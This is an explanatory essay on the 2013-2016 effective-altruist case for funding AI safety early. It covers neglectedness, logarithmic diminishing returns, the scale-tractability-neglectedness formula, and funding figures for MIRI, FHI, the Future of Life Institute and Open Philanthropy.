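# Neglectedness and diminishing returns as grounds for early AI safety funding

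## What was the argument that early AI safety funding had outsized value?

AI safety is work meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between about 2013 and 2016, few people did this work and it had little funding. Researchers and donors in and around effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, saw this shortage as a reason to act, arguing that the first researchers and dollars would be worth far more than later ones. Their argument drew partly on economics and partly on a formula for comparing causes, and it depended on several assumptions about how effort leads to progress.

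### The risk and the movement

These people expected that someone would one day build AI that matched human abilities across most kinds of work, and later AI that far exceeded them, which they called superintelligence. If such a system pursued goals its makers had not intended, people might be unable to correct it. One research task of the time was the "value-loading problem", or how to give a machine the right values in the first place.

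Few of them thought the deadline was close. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of such work, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers in the survey, the median was 2050. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and developed much of the mathematics behind the argument, wrote in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that almost everyone agreed such AI was much more likely to come after the next two decades than within them. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) includes the summary of a project he led on which AI safety work to do first. According to the summary, superintelligent systems were probably many years away and would probably be designed differently from the AI systems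 of the time.

Many in the movement classed a catastrophe from AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future might hold. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the effective altruist careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the weight given to such risks by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if future generations count too, because it could prevent a million of them, assuming one generation a century for 100 million years.

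Effective altruists started with global health, where good data existed. In one set of estimates that 80,000 Hours describes, the best health treatments were about ten times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. This suggested that the choice of problem might matter at least as much as the choice of treatment, so effective altruists began to compare whole causes by how much good one more dollar, or one more person's career, would do in each.

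### Marginal value and diminishing returns

The average value of work on a problem is the total good it has done divided by the total resources spent on it. The marginal value is the good that the next unit of resources would do. A donor needs to know the marginal value, which can differ greatly from the average. Mass vaccination, for example, has been among the most cost-effective things anyone has done for global health, so its average value is very high. But the Gates Foundation and others now fund much of it, so a new donor has to look for something else, which will probably do less good per dollar.

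Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared it to gold mining in *Prospecting for Gold*, a talk to effective altruists. The first people to reach a new goldfield pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later arrivals need large teams and heavy machinery. He applied the idea to AI, where he said the first book on superintelligence was "a pretty big deal compared to the 101st book on the topic."

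Diminishing returns can be steep or gentle, and the argument for early funding used a particular version, logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of total effort brings the same progress. Going from $1 million to $2 million then brings as much progress as going from $100 million to $200 million. The first step costs $1 million and the second costs $100 million, so a dollar spent on the first buys a hundred times as much. In symbols, if *W* is the total work done on a problem and *X* is the progress made, then

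*X = a* log *W* (plus a constant)

for some fixed number *a*. The slope of that curve is *a/W*, which means that marginal value is proportional to one over total effort.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for research fields and other areas with many separate problems, under which each doubling of spending yields roughly the same benefit. He considered it a good first approximation over a reasonable middle range of spending. He based it on a model in which the difficulty of problems varies by many orders of magnitude and people solve the easiest ones first.

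### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The second ingredient was a way of splitting marginal value into parts. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky. Around 2013, at the charity evaluator GiveWell, he began to judge causes by their importance, their tractability and how crowded they were. Cotton-Barratt turned these loose criteria into quantities in late 2014, and his 2016 talk brought the result to a wider audience as a product of three ratios:

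value per extra unit of effort = (value gained ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort)

The first ratio is scale, the value of solving a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, the percentage increase in effort from one extra dollar. It equals one divided by total effort, so it is larger where people have spent less. Cotton-Barratt preferred "uncrowdedness" because people often call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources, and he meant only that few people were working on it.

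A hypothetical example shows how scale, tractability and neglectedness combine. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem would save 50 lives, that a 10% rise in spending would solve that 1%, and that current spending is $1 million. The rise would cost $100,000 and save 50 lives, or one life for every $2,000. If current spending were $100 million instead, with the same scale and tractability, a 10% rise would cost $10 million and still save 50 lives, or one life for every $200,000, a hundredfold difference due entirely to neglectedness.

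With *V* for value, the same product reads

d*V*/d*W* = (d*V*/d*X*) × (d*X* ÷ (d*W*/*W*)) × (1/*W*)

Multiplying the three terms cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in effort, since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves value per unit of effort. Cotton-Barratt called the step mathematically trivial but defended it because people may find the three terms easier to estimate than the whole. The equation is true by construction, so it holds whether returns to effort diminish, stay constant or increase.

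For the same reason, the formula alone doesn't justify preferring neglected problems. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, work through the two simplest cases. Under logarithmic returns, tractability is a constant, *a*, however much work people have done, so a smaller total always means a higher marginal value. Under linear returns, every unit of effort brings the same progress, so tractability rises in proportion to total effort and exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. In the table, each doubling of the total solves 1 percentage point of the problem in the logarithmic case, and each $1 million solves 0.1 of a point in the linear case.

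| Returns | Spent so far | Progress from doubling that sum | Progress per $1 million during the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $1 million | 1 point | 1 point |
| Logarithmic | $100 million | 1 point | 0.01 point |
| Linear | $1 million | 0.1 point | 0.1 point |
| Linear | $100 million | 10 points | 0.1 point |

In the linear rows, a newcomer does equally well at either level of spending. In one intermediate case, marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, so a hundredfold difference in spending makes only a tenfold difference in what a dollar achieves.

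The same caution applies to comparisons between different problems. A problem that receives a hundredth as much money as another loses its advantage if it is also a hundred times less tractable. Cotton-Barratt gave perpetual motion machines as an extreme example. Almost nobody works on them and success would be wonderful, but more funding would not produce any progress.

Supporters of the argument had a reason to think that tractability would usually hold up. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014) estimates how much a funder gains by paying for research now instead of a year later. The answer is *kB/z*, where *B* is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, *z* is the total invested so far, and *k* measures how readily further investment turns into a chance of success. This formula matches the three-factor model, which Cotton-Barratt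 had not set out to reproduce, and he took the match as some evidence that the model was robust.

His formula for *k* also suggested that a large error about a problem's difficulty need not change the estimate much. In his basic model, *k* is *p*/ln(*y/z*), where *p* is the chance of success by the time total investment rises from *z* to *y*. Suppose one person sees an even chance of success after a hundredfold increase in investment, and another sees an even chance only after a ten-thousandfold increase. They disagree by a factor of 100 about the resources required, but the second person's *k* is half the first's. This works only for problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy. If success is close to impossible, *p* is tiny and so *k* is much lower. If the problem is certain to be hard, as with sending people to other stars, the basic model does not apply.

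Published scoring systems show the same imbalance between the factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses scales on which two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with direct spending of $1 million a year scores 10 for neglectedness, and one with $10 billion scores 2. Kwa (2022) observed in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that these scales allow eight orders of magnitude for scale, six for neglectedness and four for tractability, but argued that tractability varies by only two or three. If so, a very large difference in neglectedness will often determine which of two problems of similar scale ranks higher.

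### Absolute and marginal priority

Cotton-Barratt distinguished two meanings of "priority". Absolute priority concerns how much the world should spend on a problem in total, while marginal priority concerns where the next dollar should go, given what people already spend. "AI safety should be a priority" is easily taken in the absolute sense, as a claim that the world should spend more on AI safety than on, say, climate change.

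He illustrated the difference with two deposits of gold, one small and easy to dig, the other much larger but harder. The first miner should go to the small deposit. Once that miner has taken most of its gold, the next ten should go to the large one, which therefore gets more miners in total. Climate change might likewise call for a very large share of the world's resources and yet be a poor use of an extra dollar, because so much money already goes to it. He thought marginal priority was the right notion for individuals and small groups, while absolute priority was often right for a society deciding what to do as a whole.

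The case for early AI safety funding was about where an additional dollar would do the most good, given what others were already spending. Its supporters could believe that the world should spend far more on climate change than on AI safety and still give their own money to AI safety. That conclusion also holds only for a time, because the value of an additional dollar falls as other donors arrive, even though the problem is as serious as before.

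### The argument in steps

Together these ideas yield an argument with six premises and a conclusion.

1. The stakes are large. A catastrophe from advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently close off most of humanity's future, so removing even a small part of the risk would have enormous value. This is a claim about scale.

2. Little is spent. The money and people devoted to AI safety are very few, both beside what other large problems receive and beside what AI safety itself will receive later. This is a claim about neglectedness.

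3. Returns diminish about logarithmically, even at the start. Each doubling of effort brings roughly the same progress, and the rule covers the first few doublings, when the whole field is a handful of people. Tractability therefore does not sink to cancel the advantage of neglectedness.

4. Progress is possible now. Researchers can do something today that will lower the risk, even though the dangerous systems do not exist and nobody knows how engineers will build them.

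5. Later workers will not make early work redundant. Research that nobody does now will often get done later, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, so the value of doing it early is the lasting difference between the two histories. His 2015 paper made the point sharper. There the marginal chance of success is proportional to 1/*x*, and Cotton-Barratt defined *x* as all the resources that the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution, future resources included. The premise is that early effort keeps a large value after allowing for everything that later people will do, either because they build on its results or because it brings more of them into the field.

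6. Extra work does more good than harm. The premise grants that some efforts may backfire. Work that assumes AI is coming soon could, for instance, make the whole subject look silly if AI then fails to arrive, and Cotton-Barratt mentioned that danger himself. It holds that the benefits of an additional dollar or researcher outweigh such damage on balance.

Proponents concluded that adding a dollar or a researcher to AI safety in those years was worth far more than doing so after the field had grown, and more than adding one to most better-funded problems.

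The comparison between early and late funding depends almost entirely on how returns diminish and on what later workers would have done anyway, because the same catastrophe is at stake in both cases. If the logarithmic rule held from the beginning and later work did not reduce the value of early work, a dollar given when the field had spent $1 million would do a hundred times as much good as a dollar given when it had spent $100 million. The comparison with other causes also depends on the size of the problem, since a small problem can be just as neglected as a large one.

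## Who used the argument between 2013 and 2016, and how small was the field?

People made the case for early AI safety funding at different strengths. The weakest claim was that few people worked on the problem. The three-factor comparison was stronger because it weighed neglectedness together with scale and tractability. The strongest claim was that returns to AI safety work were logarithmic, and only this claim supports the hundredfold gap between early and late dollars. A donor could accept that few people worked on AI safety and still doubt that one more person would help, or accept the three-factor comparison without any view on how fast returns fall.

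### Two organisations, 2013 and 2014

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at every cognitive task. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it to study existential risks of all kinds.

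MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were both small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview of the cause for donors, lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and FHI's 2013 budget as about $1 million. Together, they had roughly $2.2 million a year, but this overstates the money for AI because FHI also worked on other risks.

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining around mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI. Peter found the complaint "somewhat plausible". This was the weakest form of the claim, because it came from someone with an obvious interest in making it and, taken literally, left out the Oxford institute.

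Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Its best-known example is an AI that manages a paperclip factory and, told to maximise production, converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. GiveWell did not endorse every argument in the book but considered it the most detailed case for any particular risk from AI. That case is mainly about scale, since it concerns how bad the outcome could be and why an AI with a harmless-looking goal might cause it. The book also made the field less isolated. Peter credited it with helping to bring about much of the change he saw by 2016, when he found a MIRI talk at an effective altruism conference hard to distinguish from one by a speaker with mainstream AI affiliations.

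The Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created to find causes for large donations, was already looking at AI as one of several global catastrophic risks. GiveWell said it was interested early on because the stakes were potentially high (scale) and philanthropists seemed to be paying the subject little attention (neglectedness). Tractability was still to be settled. Staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments, and between February and April 2014 GiveWell interviewed three of them, Stuart Russell, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich. Staff paused the investigation when they heard that a conference on the subject was coming, though they kept up with major new writing such as Bostrom's book.

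### The Musk gift and the first grants, 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held that conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That was more than four times the combined annual income of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

The institute also published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and the deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. GiveWell was unsure how many of them meant to endorse work on losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that the problem deserved to be taken more seriously if they did, and that if they didn't, people well placed to examine the problem were failing to do so, which was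 also a reason to prepare for it. Since GiveWell saw a reason to act either way, the letter was of little use in testing whether action was warranted. It did show that public support for the research had spread well beyond the few people doing it.

The first round of grants was to distribute about $6 million of Musk's gift. GiveWell counted over 300 applications to the institute, requesting nearly $100 million in total. The institute itself reported "nearly 300 applicants" in its announcement, which Open Philanthropy quotes in its account of the round.

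Open Philanthropy staff read the first-round proposals and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. They recommended a further $1,186,000, which Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015. With roughly $7.2 million available, the round could cover about 7% of the money requested. It paid for 37 projects, including research on how AI systems could learn human preferences from behaviour, a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, a study of human control over autonomous weapons and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

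The applications show that many academics would work on these questions if somebody paid them, but not that 300 people were already doing so or that another $90 million would have been well spent. Open Philanthropy thought the proposals strong overall but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" in the first round than the institute's polling of reviewers had led it to expect. Some good applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, possibly because reviewers had steered finalists towards budgets under $100,000. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

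The funder based its decision more on the state of the field than on any formula. This was the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and the funder saw it as an unusual chance to take part in early field-building, meaning work that increases the number, skill or standing of future researchers. It worried that talented applicants who were turned down might lose interest in the subject for good. It also admitted that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, which lowers the value of the grant as a purchase of research, but it did not consider this a major concern because it also valued the effect on the field. On that view, an early grant is worth more than the research it produces, which strengthens the case for early funding whether or not returns to research are logarithmic.

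### Where the logarithmic claim appeared

One of the 37 grants paid for research on the value of AI safety work itself. The Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group that included Cotton-Barratt, had proposed to model "the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety", according to the abstract the Future of Life Institute published. Kumar lists the recommended amount as $119,670.

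According to the abstract, the best use of money depends on when human-level AI arrives, what design produces it and whether better systems quickly replace the first one. Direct safety work is preferable if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and building the field's capacity look better if it is distant. The researchers planned to estimate how likely each scenario was from existing forecasts and expert judgement. They also planned to study how well people in the past had predicted the right ways to deal with coming problems, to measure how much less effective work is when done far in advance. The model would then combine these estimates, allow for diminishing marginal returns and produce recommendations for funders and policymakers.

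The project's abstract specifies diminishing returns but not a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt supplied the curve in his 2015 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He thought it fitted AI safety because nobody knew how hard the problem was, even to within several orders of magnitude. He concluded that, all else equal, people should prefer to work on existential risks earlier, and to work on those that might arrive early.

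This is the full logarithmic claim applied to AI safety, but Cotton-Barratt did not use it there to show that AI safety was a better cause than others. He assumed that the field had high expected value, so his model did not address whether it deserved money at all. He asked how to divide resources within the field between preparing for AI that arrives within two decades and AI that arrives in the five decades after that.

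The claim also circulated among people who knew one another. Cotton-Barratt took the numbers for his model from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he thanked Ord, Bostrom, Daniel Dewey, Carl Shulman, Seb Farquhar and others for comments, conversation or estimates. Max Dalton, a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, later built a model of how extra money and people produce progress on a safety problem. Logarithmic returns had a longer history outside AI. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed such a law for scientific fields in 1978, as Cotton-Barratt noted, and Cotton-Barratt's own statement of the law did not mention AI.

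Others outside this circle may have applied the logarithmic rule to AI safety in these years, but the best-known appeals for money, such as MIRI's, were based on other arguments.

### MIRI's appeal to give now

In July 2015, during its summer fundraiser, MIRI published *MIRI Fundraiser Why Now Matters* (Soares, 2015), a post on why donors should give immediately. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years.

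The first of Soares's two reasons was that big funders might soon arrive. The US National Science Foundation looked as though it might start funding AI safety research, and Stuart Russell already had some money from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Soares thought public funding might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he believed had happened with nanotechnology, but he would have bet that money would be much easier to find in five years.

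His second reason was that MIRI's growth in 2015 would do more than growth later. AI researchers were starting to take long-term risks seriously but had little agreement on how to approach them, so a small group could still influence the whole field's methods and questions. Soares feared that without that influence, the new interest would go into making drones and driverless cars safer. He thought that if MIRI began to expand only in 2018, it might already have missed several big opportunities.

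Neither reason requires returns to be logarithmic. The first is a version of the neglectedness argument, because it depends on the value of a donation falling as other donors appear. The second is that early researchers choose the questions that later ones work on, which would be an advantage even if returns to research did not diminish.

The exchange rate Soares offered is also milder than the logarithmic rule could imply. Someone indifferent between $10 million now and $20 million in five years is discounting the future at about 15% a year. That rate is well above ordinary investment returns, but a twofold difference is far smaller than a hundredfold one. Soares presumably meant the ratio as a minimum, since he also called present donations "worth much more" than later ones. His trade is also weak evidence of the value of the next small donation, because $10 million was about eight times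 MIRI's 2014 revenue and the last of those dollars would have done less for MIRI than the first.

Readers questioned his use of the word "need". One asked whether MIRI had enough money to grow and wanted enough to grow faster, and was told that this was a fair summary. Another was inclined to give more once MIRI had closer ties to mainstream AI researchers, but expected donations to have less impact by then. Any donor who accepted the argument for early giving faced the same difficulty, because other donors would probably start giving at the same time as the evidence to justify a gift appeared.

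MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 people in its 2015 summer fundraiser, as Soares reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser How We Could Scale* (2015). It was MIRI's biggest fundraiser to that point.

### Open Philanthropy's decision, 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy staff attended the Puerto Rico conference and then resumed their investigation. In March 2015 they named AI a priority among global catastrophic risks, and in August GiveWell published its overview.

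GiveWell described the overview as shallow, meaning that staff had spent limited time on it rather than working until they had answered every question. On neglectedness, GiveWell observed that very few researchers were dedicated to the risks the overview described, and that very little of the existing attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Campos and Schiff record a similar criticism about expertise at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where only a minority of members were said to have a background in technical AI research.

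The overview also raised a serious objection to acting early, which was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Others might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand, which could make the early work redundant. GiveWell replied that powerful systems might come sooner than expected, and that a mature research effort might be needed years before they arrived. It concluded only that work at the time could "potentially" improve preparation. In September GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that the project had raised the priority of AI risk and hoped to decide within six months whether to hire someone to work on it full-time.

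80,000 Hours was using the same criteria. In April 2016 it released a profile of the problem for people choosing careers. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, described work on the risks as "mostly neglected", with total funding "well under $10 million a year". The organisation credited Open Philanthropy with first creating the three-factor framework, and in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* it thanked Cotton-Barratt in particular for help with the design. His mathematics therefore reached people who may never have read his report on AI.

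In May 2016, after several years on the question, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same main title as the overview, he applied the three-factor comparison by name. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability, which had long been his biggest reservation.

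Karnofsky had several grounds for the neglectedness rating. AI research was large and growing, with plenty of corporate money, but most of it was not aimed at reducing the risks. The few organisations that did focus on the risks mostly had ties to effective altruism, and their staff overlapped little with experienced researchers in mainstream AI. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to lead this work, but he thought their field gave them little incentive to do so. He also saw a gap in policy, where he wanted institutions to work out how governments and companies should respond if AI transformed the world, and especially how to prevent its misuse.

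Karnofsky then considered who else might fund the work. Musk had turned his time and much of his money to OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI research company at the time. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Governments had some interest but seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. He therefore judged that Open Philanthropy's planned activities would not duplicate anyone else's.

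Karnofsky's grounds are better evidence than a low spending total would have been, because he identified particular kinds of work that he believed people could do and nobody was funding. Spending could also be low in a field with nothing useful to fund. His claim that the amount of work was "well short of what it productively could be" is about absolute priority, since it concerns how large the field should be. His claim about priority at the margin came from his survey of other funders. His case never depended on how much more the first million dollars would achieve than the tenth.

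Karnofsky also put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He considered a 20-year horizon urgent because philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so highly that year.

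He called the decision a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was placing on its other focus areas, mainly in terms of senior staff time, which was the scarcer resource. He was not sure of finding very large funding opportunities in 2016, but Open Philanthropy went on to give $5.5 million towards the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called it Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to the field so far.

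### What the figures counted

Farquhar, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a fuller count in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017). He added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. The table lists his totals with the other figures from the period.

| Source | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
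| GiveWell | About $1 million | Future of Humanity Institute's budget for 2013, all risks |
| GiveWell | $1,237,557 | MIRI's revenue in 2014 |
| AI Impacts | $1.75 million | Spending in 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Open Philanthropy | $10 million | Musk's gift in 2015, for use over several years |
| AI Impacts | $3.28 million | Spending across the field in 2015 |
| 80,000 Hours | Well under $10 million | Annual funding as of April 2016 |
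| AI Impacts | $6.56 million | Spending across the field in 2016 |

The totals agree reasonably well after accounting for differences in definition. Farquhar counted spending in the year the work took place, and for organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, he included only that part. This helps explain why his 2014 total is lower than the sum of MIRI's revenue and the Oxford institute's budget. Musk's $10 million is missing from the 2015 total because Farquhar assumed that the researchers who won grants spent nothing that year and 37% of their money in 2016. Large commitments could therefore exist well before they appeared in the spending figures. The Berkeley grant alone equalled more than four-fifths of all the spending he counted for 2016.

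His count deliberately excludes near-term AI policy and the work of computer scientists who were verifying, controlling or understanding AI systems for other reasons. He said the relevance of this work was hard to assess and its budgets hard to find. Because the total is so small, the omission could matter a great deal. If mainstream research had contributed the equivalent of $1.75 million in 2014, the effective total would have doubled and neglectedness would have halved. 80,000 Hours handles this problem by counting only direct effort under neglectedness and giving a lower tractability score to problems on which other people make progress indirectly. That is consistent, but it moves the uncertainty into tractability, which is the hardest factor to estimate.

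Spending was also an imperfect measure of effort. Farquhar estimated that each industry researcher cost roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, and noted that someone who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Several researchers had made such moves, so part of the growth in spending in 2016 reflected higher pay. The number of organisations also overstated the effort. More than 50 had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, but many were single grants. MIRI, still the largest research group, had seven research fellows at the end of that year, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived.

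Growth was also uneven. In 2016, spending on AI strategy, which covers questions such as how governments should prepare, rose by about 20%, while the field's total spending doubled. A donor who treated AI safety as a single problem would have missed that strategy was becoming crowded much more slowly than the rest of the field.

Even with these corrections, the field was tiny, with annual spending in the low millions of dollars. How quickly the value of a dollar fell depends on which spending total goes into the formula. Annual spending grew by a factor of 3.75 between 2014 and 2016, so under the logarithmic rule a dollar in 2016 was worth a little over a quarter as much as a dollar in 2014. Cumulative spending from the start of 2014 rose from $1.75 million at the end of that year to $11.59 million at the end of 2016, so by that measure the value of a dollar fell to less than a sixth of what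 it had been. In Cotton-Barratt's model of direct work, the total also includes future spending, so it is the same for a dollar spent in either year, and diminishing returns alone give the earlier dollar no advantage.

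## Why would returns to research grow with the logarithm of effort?

The three-factor formula is true for any pattern of returns, so the logarithmic rule needs separate support. In a series of posts in 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithmic curve both for a single problem of unknown difficulty, where it describes what a funder should expect before the work is done, and for a field containing many problems, where it describes what researchers go on to achieve.

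### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt was interested in problems where no one can reliably estimate the effort required, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics or writing down a precise description of human values. People need to solve each of these only once, and they have no record of similar tasks on which to base an estimate. By contrast, giving a laptop to every child would be a huge task, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well.

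He assumed that every such problem has a difficulty, *D*, and that researchers achieve nothing until they have put in *D* resources, at which point they solve the problem completely. Since nobody knows *D*, a funder has to assign probabilities to its possible values. The chance that a given amount of effort will solve the problem is the probability that *D* is no larger than that amount. This probability rises smoothly with effort, even though success itself would come all at once.

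The derivation requires the funder to be severely uncertain about the problem's difficulty, *D*. Cotton-Barratt's test was that, for any amount *X*, the funder should put no more than a 30% probability on *D* lying between *X* and 10*X*, though he treated the 30% as adjustable. A funder who passes the test does not know the difficulty even to the nearest order of magnitude, so a graph of their beliefs on a logarithmic scale will be broad and probably smooth, with one peak.

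Cotton-Barratt replaced this broad hump with a flat-topped box, a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude within a range. The range runs from *x*, the effort at which success first becomes plausible, to *y*, the effort at which success is certain in the model. A box passes the 30% test only if *y* is at least about 2,150 times *x*. He admitted that the box was a crude fit, but in his example it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

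For any effort *z* between *x* and *y*, the chance of success is the fraction of the box that lies below *z*:

chance of success by *z* = ln(*z/x*) ÷ ln(*y/x*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *w* is the width of the box, ln(*y/x*), then the slope of this curve is 1/(*zw*). This slope is the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem. It is inversely proportional to total effort, as it must be if returns grow with the logarithm of effort.

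Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. The range covers four orders of magnitude, each with a 25% probability, and *w* is about 9.21. Every doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but the first doubling takes 100 researcher-years and the last takes 500,000. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 0.0011 when it is 10,000, the hundredfold gap that the case for early funding relied on.

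A large error about the top of the range changes these figures little, but an error about the bottom can change them completely. Raising *x* a hundredfold, to 10,000, leaves no chance of solving the problem within the first 10,000 researcher-years.

Cotton-Barratt knew that people can sometimes see that success is not close. For example, nobody thinks another $100 will solve fusion today. In a later post on cost-effectiveness, he argued that an extra dollar is still valuable because it brings the eventual solution forward. If other funders will be spending *R* dollars a year when the breakthrough comes, and do not change their plans in response, the extra dollar brings it forward by 1/*R* of a year. Using round numbers for fusion, he assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success by the time total investment had grown a hundredfold.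 On these assumptions, each extra dollar would be worth about $22 to society.

### Updating after failure

The slope 1/(*zw*) is a judgement made before any work begins. It includes the possibility that researchers will already have solved the problem by the time they reach *z*. A donor who arrives later and finds the problem unsolved has learned that *D* is larger than *z*, and should cut off the part of the box below that point. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then

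1 ÷ (*z* ln(*y/z*))

which is always somewhat higher than the original estimate. In the example, there was an even chance of a solution by 10,000 researcher-years, so learning that none has come doubles the value of the next one. To that donor, a researcher-year is worth about a fiftieth of what it was at the start, instead of a hundredth.

Cotton-Barratt compared the box with a model for someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem. That ignorance leads to a power law for the problem's difficulty. If work so far has not succeeded, the power law becomes a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large difficulties. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then *α/z*, where the constant *α* sets how quickly the tail thins out. The table compares the models for one additional researcher-year, using *α* = 0.1.

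| Researcher-years so far | Box, judged at the outset | Box, after failure so far | Pareto, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.0022% | 0.0010% |
| 100,000 | 0.00011% | 0.00043% | 0.00010% |

The models give similar results at first but differ at high levels of effort. Under the box model, the problem is certain to be solved by a million researcher-years. If it is still unsolved after about 368,000, the chance of solving it with each further researcher-year starts to rise, which is surely an artefact of the model. Under the Pareto model, every further doubling of effort has the same 6.7% chance of success, and there is a 40% chance that the problem is still unsolved after a million researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt thought people would find it easier to estimate the top of a box than the value of *α*.

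The Pareto model came from work on AI. MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice of a working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, explains that they used it to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained before human-level AI. They concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Forecasters later used a related approach in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which starts from the inputs to AI research and the fact that nobody had built such a system by the end of 2020. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.)

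Neither model allows for an unsolvable problem. When a reader raised this under the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt replied that one should multiply the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. This lowers the value of every researcher-year by the same proportion, so it weakens the case for working on the problem but doesn't change how early work compares with late work.

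The logarithmic rule fails more badly when the difficulty is partly known. Cotton-Barratt described a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort. The total must be at least 1,000, and many of the plausible totals may be just above that, so returns in that range are not even roughly logarithmic. He also considered a problem with a known but slow solution that takes 100,000 units. The probability distribution for the total effort needed then has a spike at 100,000, and the logarithmic rule applies only to the search for a quicker solution.

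### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt's second derivation considers a field of many problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit, instead of a single problem. It requires that the difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and don't correlate strongly with the benefits. He also excludes very heavy-tailed benefits, where one discovery matters far more than the next best, because progress would then come in a single jump.

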